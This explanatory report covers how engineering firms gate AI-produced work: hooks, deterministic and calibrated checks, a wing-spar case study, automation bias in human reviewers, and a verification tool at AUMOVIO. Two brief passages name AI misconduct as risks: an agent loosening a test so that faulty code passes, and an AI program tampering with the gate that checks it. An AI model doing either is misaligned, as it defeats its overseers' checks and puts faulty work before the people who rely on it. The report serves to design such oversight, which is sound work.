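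Some developers in the 2026 survey already work this way. One wanted human approval enforced by "actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before new code joins the main version, and can block the change if nobody has approved it. Others described firewalls, restricted environments and separate identities for agents that help run infrastructure. Unless someone has configured them badly, these measures stop an agent from breaking the rule "prohibit AI from changing live systems on its own", whereas a prompt relies on the agent to comply.

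Permissions are harder to use when the agent needs the access to do its job. An agent that writes tests must be able to edit them, and it could loosen one until faulty code passes. Account settings can't distinguish that edit from a legitimate correction, so someone has to compare the changed test with the requirement it is supposed to check.

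## Acceptance checks for AI-produced engineering work: a wing-spar analysis

An account setting can stop an agent from changing live systems, but judging the quality of the agent's work takes an acceptance check on the work itself. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026), a researcher at Queen's University Belfast, proposes a way to choose a check for each step of an engineering job and tries it on part of an aircraft wing. Tan thinks that having a human review every AI contribution is too crude. A program can measure the holes in a drawing more reliably than a tired engineer can, but it can't judge whether the design is sensible.

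### Choosing a check for each step

The framework divides a job into units of work and gives each unit one of six arrangements:

| Arrangement | Possible use | What it guarantees | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check: a program applies fixed rules to the AI's product | The geometry of a part | Everything admitted meets the written rules, provided the program applies them correctly | The AI tries again, or an engineer does the work |
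| Statistically calibrated check: a score decides what to admit | Summaries of thousands of inspection records | A maximum error rate among admitted items and a minimum share admitted, at a stated confidence | An engineer reviews the item |
| Human judgement with AI advice | Deciding whether a stress model is realistic | An authorised person made the decision, and all AI advice carries a label | She asks for more analysis or records the question as open |
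| Human ruling on an AI product | A draft report | Nothing goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance | She revises or rejects the draft |
| Retained conventional tool | Calculating stresses | The established tool produced the result, under conditions for which it has supporting evidence | The work stops |
| No AI | Work that the company reserves for people | No AI product contributed | The team can't claim that AI stayed out |

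The team chooses an arrangement by considering the following cases in order. If a conventional tool already does the job and AI would add nothing useful, the team keeps the tool. If AI can't help or the company doesn't permit it, people do the work without it. If AI can help but its output isn't allowed to become the finished item, the team uses it only for advice. Otherwise the team uses a deterministic check if it has one, a calibrated check if it has only that, and a human ruling if it has neither. The check must already exist, so a team still writing its checking program has to rely on a human ruling until the program is finished.

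The team also records the evidence behind each guarantee, such as tests of the checking program or the name and authority of the person who decides. Until that evidence is complete, the team does not use AI in the unit and continues to follow the company's existing process.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades uses of language models by how independently the model works and how serious a mistake would be. A use that is high on both scales needs comprehensive validation, but the grade doesn't show which kind of validation is possible. Tan's questions do, but they don't directly address harm, so a wing and a bookshelf could get the same checks. A company could use Tan's questions to choose the kind of check, and decide how much evidence it needs based on the possible harm.

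### How a part can pass every check and still be wrong

Suppose the lifting-equipment firm has AI design a steel bracket that fitters will bolt to a beam. The firm turns the requirement into four checks:

- The plate is at least 12 mm thick.
- It has four holes, each 18 mm across.
- Each hole is within 0.1 mm of its planned position.
- The calculated stress is below the limit.

The AI stiffens the bracket by adding a rib 2 mm from the edge of one hole. The bracket passes all four checks, but the rib leaves no room for the bolt's head, so the fitters can't use that hole.

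The checking program is sound, meaning it never accepts a bracket that breaks one of the four rules. But the rules are not faithful to the requirement, because nobody wrote one about room for the bolts. If the program were unsound, for example because it sometimes read a 12 mm hole as 18 mm, the firm could find the fault by testing it on brackets that break the rules. Testing the program against the same four rules can't show that a fifth is missing.

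A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program is sound, but generally no proof can show that its rules are faithful to a requirement written in ordinary language. Tan therefore treats approving the rules as a decision someone has to record and defend. A second engineer can provide useful evidence by writing her own rules from the original requirement and comparing the two lists. A human reviewer can also check what the program doesn't measure. But nobody will notice the rib if the firm tells her to look only at the choice of steel because the program handles the geometry.

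Tan derives a formula for how much this matters when a task recurs. Let *a* be the share of the AI's brackets that the gate admits, *q* the share of those jobs that engineers would have got wrong without AI, and *g* the share of admitted brackets that pass every check but are still unusable. If the checker is sound and the firm handles rejected brackets as well as it did before, the share of good brackets changes by *a*(*q* − *g*).

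If the gate admits 80% of jobs, *q* is 2% and *g* is 0.5%, the share of good brackets rises by 1.2 percentage points. If *g* were 3%, the share would fall by 0.8 points, even if the checker never made a mistake. The firm also has to estimate *q* from the jobs that the gate admits. If the AI succeeds only on easy brackets, comparing it with the engineers' error rate on all brackets would make the AI look better than it is.

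### What 300 correct results prove

A calibrated check suits repetitive, high-volume work that no program can fully check. Tan's hypothetical example is AI-written summaries of inspection records. Software scores each summary and admits those above a threshold. Before relying on the software, an engineer examines a sample of 300 admitted summaries and finds no errors.

The reasoning is the same as in the brake tool's test. If a check of *n* independent summaries finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that error rate, the chance of all *n* summaries being correct would be only 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is about 3/*n*. For *n* = 300 this is 1%, compared with 0.994% from the exact formula. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

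The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 300 are a random sample of the summaries the gate will admit in use. A sample from one workshop proves little about another.
- The summaries are independent. Thirty summaries of the same engine may all repeat one mistake.
- The team fixed the threshold beforehand. If it raised the threshold until the errors disappeared, it needs a fresh sample.
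- The model stays the same. A new version needs a new calibration.
- The engineer recognises an error when she sees one.

Rejected summaries don't count towards the 300, so if the gate accepts three in four, she needs about 400. Agreement among several AI models is no substitute, since they may all make the same mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors. A calibrated check also makes no sense for a one-off design, because there is no population of similar designs to sample.

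### The wing spar

A spar is a main beam inside a wing. Tan analysed a tapered aluminium segment 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end and loaded at the other. It has flanges along the top and bottom, a vertical web with four holes between them, and three stiffeners.

The analysis had 17 units of work. One used a deterministic check, six used conventional tools, four needed a human ruling on AI-produced work, and six needed human judgement with AI advice. Before asking the AI to draw the spar, Tan fixed the requirements, limits and software versions and recorded digital fingerprints of them, so that later changes could be detected.

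A deterministic gate checked the computer-aided design (CAD) program that draws the spar. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this program in about 40 seconds without seeing the checker or the reference design. The gate ran the program, reopened the resulting file and measured the geometry, with a tolerance of a thousandth of a millimetre for positions. The drawing passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the AI could have tried twice more. If those attempts had also failed, an engineer's own program would have had to pass the same gate, and the work would have stopped if that program failed too.

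One success is very little evidence of the model's reliability. Even if this task were drawn at random from many similar ones, the exact formula with *n* = 1 would allow a failure rate of up to 95%. Confidence in the result comes from the gate, which Tan had tested on 32 cases beforehand. It rejected all 15 deliberately damaged versions of the geometry, including one in which a program printed the correct overall dimensions but had moved a hole.

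Conventional software then calculated the stresses by finite-element analysis, which divides a part into a mesh of small pieces. If a finer mesh gives a noticeably different stress, the calculation hasn't converged and the engineer can't yet rely on it. Tan's rule required each stress to stay below the metal's yield strength and to change by no more than 5% between a medium mesh of 12,152 pieces and a fine one of 47,046. Buckling factors could change by no more than 1%. These were the results at the highest upward load:

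| Result | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Required | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress (MPa) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | At most 469 | No |
| Stiffener stress (MPa) | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | At most 462 | No |
| Web stress (MPa) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | At most 462 | Yes |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | At least 1.5 | Yes |

The evaluation program returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, which covered two load levels in each direction, and the workflow sent them to a person. Both buckling criteria passed. The flange reached only 53% of its limit, so a hurried engineer might well have approved it.

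The flange result also showed that one rule didn't serve its purpose. Tan had excluded the first 20 cm from the flange measurement to avoid the misleading stress peaks expected where the model clamps the spar. But the highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the load enters the model, and it kept rising as the mesh got finer. Tan later calculated that the flange stress away from both ends changed by only 0.2%, but didn't let this change the verdict and left any new rule for a future run. The stiffener stress would have remained unresolved in any case.

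Tan also went back to the records of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026. Some checks described there as formal or statistical verification were, on the surviving evidence, unrecorded human judgements. None of the 22 items Tan examined had all the evidence the framework requires. This is a warning for companies that describe their AI output as "verified".

The new run is still one case by one author. Tan was the engineer who received the unresolved stress criteria, and had also approved them and reviewed the gate's code. The AI's program wasn't fully isolated from the rest of the computer, so a malicious program might have interfered with the gate. There was no manual run for comparison, so nobody knows whether the method saves time. The run also doesn't prove that the spar is safe, and it doesn't meet aviation's rules for tool qualification. In a better test, one engineer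 would write the checks, another would plant errors in the design, and a third would decide the unresolved cases.

### How well people check AI's work

Ten of the 17 units depended on a person who had seen material from an AI. AI had helped draft the stress criteria that Tan approved. For these ten units, the framework guarantees that an authorised person made the decision, but not that the decision was correct.

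Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. People can accept bad advice or miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An engineer who checks the bracket only where the program reported a fault would make the second mistake.

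*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital. But they are a strong reason not to assume that an expert will catch an AI's mistakes.

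AI advice can help too. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. An engineer in responsible charge, whose licence is at stake, may therefore check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

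Evidence from software is closer to engineering. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model. They found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time. According to practitioners' opinions analysed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), reviewers under pressure from large amounts of AI-written code look less closely, so they learn less and become worse at reviewing later code.

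Another AI isn't a good replacement for the human reviewer where a fixed check is possible. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), researchers planted 553 faults in records from two papers and one engineering program. A deterministic checker found all of them, while two AI judges with the same evidence found 61.8% and 57.7%. The checker probably had an advantage because fixed rules could describe these faults. An AI judge might still notice a badly placed rib that no rule covers.

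Companies can also improve human review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it. The lifting-equipment firm could have its document system hide the AI's strength calculation until the checking engineer has entered her own result, so that she couldn't copy the AI's figure unless a colleague gave it to her.

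Reviewing the output doesn't help much when the purpose of the work is to learn something. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that hazard lists and fault trees are useful mainly because engineers gain insight by making them, and that nobody can judge this insight from the finished document. If AI writes the hazard list for a hoist, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with it even though nobody at the firm has thought hard about how the hoist could fail. The engineers should write their own list first and then ask the AI what they missed.

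### Barriers rank above procedures

Safety engineers have long preferred measures that don't rely on people being careful. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, ranks ways of protecting workers from hazards. The ranking can be applied to AI in engineering, though not perfectly:

| Level | Workplace example | Equivalent for AI in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Do the task without AI |
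| 2. Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Calculate stresses with a conventional tool instead of a language model |
| 3. Engineering controls | Fit a barrier or ventilation | Block a drawing until it passes its checks |
| 4. Administrative controls | Train workers or rotate jobs | Tell engineers to review AI-generated drawings |
| 5. Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves or a respirator | No close equivalent |

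The top three levels are more effective because they need little human effort once in place. According to the defence procurement website AcqNotes, the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E similarly advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for its two most serious classes of accident.

Tan's gate is an engineering control, unlike most company AI policies, which are administrative controls. The meshing program accepts only geometry that has passed the gate, and the stress software starts only after another program has approved every input file. An engineer with a deadline can't skip these steps by ticking a box.

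CDC adds that a good engineering control prevents users from tampering with it and doesn't make their work harder. If a gate takes a day to check a drawing, engineers will look for a way around it. An automatic gate also can't block flaws it doesn't measure, so the bracket with the badly placed rib would pass, while an experienced fitter might spot the problem in seconds. The firm should therefore leave measurements to the gate so the reviewer has more time for problems like the rib.

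The lifting-equipment firm could combine the two in a rule like this:

The release system sends an AI-generated part to analysis only after it passes the current geometry checks. After three failures, an engineer draws the part, and her drawing goes through the same checks. If a stress result has not converged, the system holds the part until a named engineer from outside the project records a decision and her reasons. The quality manager approves every change to the checks. After a change, parts still in progress go through the new checks from the start. The quality manager reviews the system's log each month, and anyone who bypasses the checks loses access to the release system.

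This relies much less on the engineers' memory and goodwill than a written instruction to check AI output does. The firm still has to stop project staff from editing the release system, so someone outside the project should hold the administrator's password.

### A verification tool at AUMOVIO

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built by researchers from Amazon Web Services and the automotive company AUMOVIO. It has separate tools to generate, edit and verify code for vehicles. In many assistants, the AI decides when to check its own code. Developers at AUMOVIO could also run the verification tool themselves, whenever they wanted and on code from any source. The researchers reasoned that the model that wrote the code is poorly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny.

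Nine volunteers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks and then completed a survey. When asked which tool they had used most, four chose verification, three chose generation and three chose editing, with some choosing more than one. Verification led by only one vote, and the researchers treat only large gaps as informative. More interestingly, developers ran the verification tool on code written by people, so they evidently found it useful for more than catching the AI's mistakes. They didn't fully trust the AI's code, and only one of the nine said it always followed the rules.

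The tool's rules have the same weakness as the four checks on the bracket. They match patterns in the text of the code, such as a test that a function's input isn't empty. By this measure, AUMOVIO's existing C production code had 2.45 coding violations per function, while the best AI configuration had 1.22. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the AI wrote safer code, because human programmers often leave out a test when another part of the program has already validated the input. The checker can't detect that, so it counts a violation. The AI tends to add the test everywhere, which improves its score but uses memory and makes the code's timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own conventions, people did better, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best AI configuration.

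Developers choose when to run the tool, so it doesn't yet block any code. AUMOVIO could have it block code that breaks a rule, but with the present rules engineers would have to add pointless tests to get their code accepted. AUMOVIO could first take a random sample of 100 violations from its production code and have engineers decide which are real faults. Rules whose violations are mostly real faults could then block code, and the others could just produce a warning.
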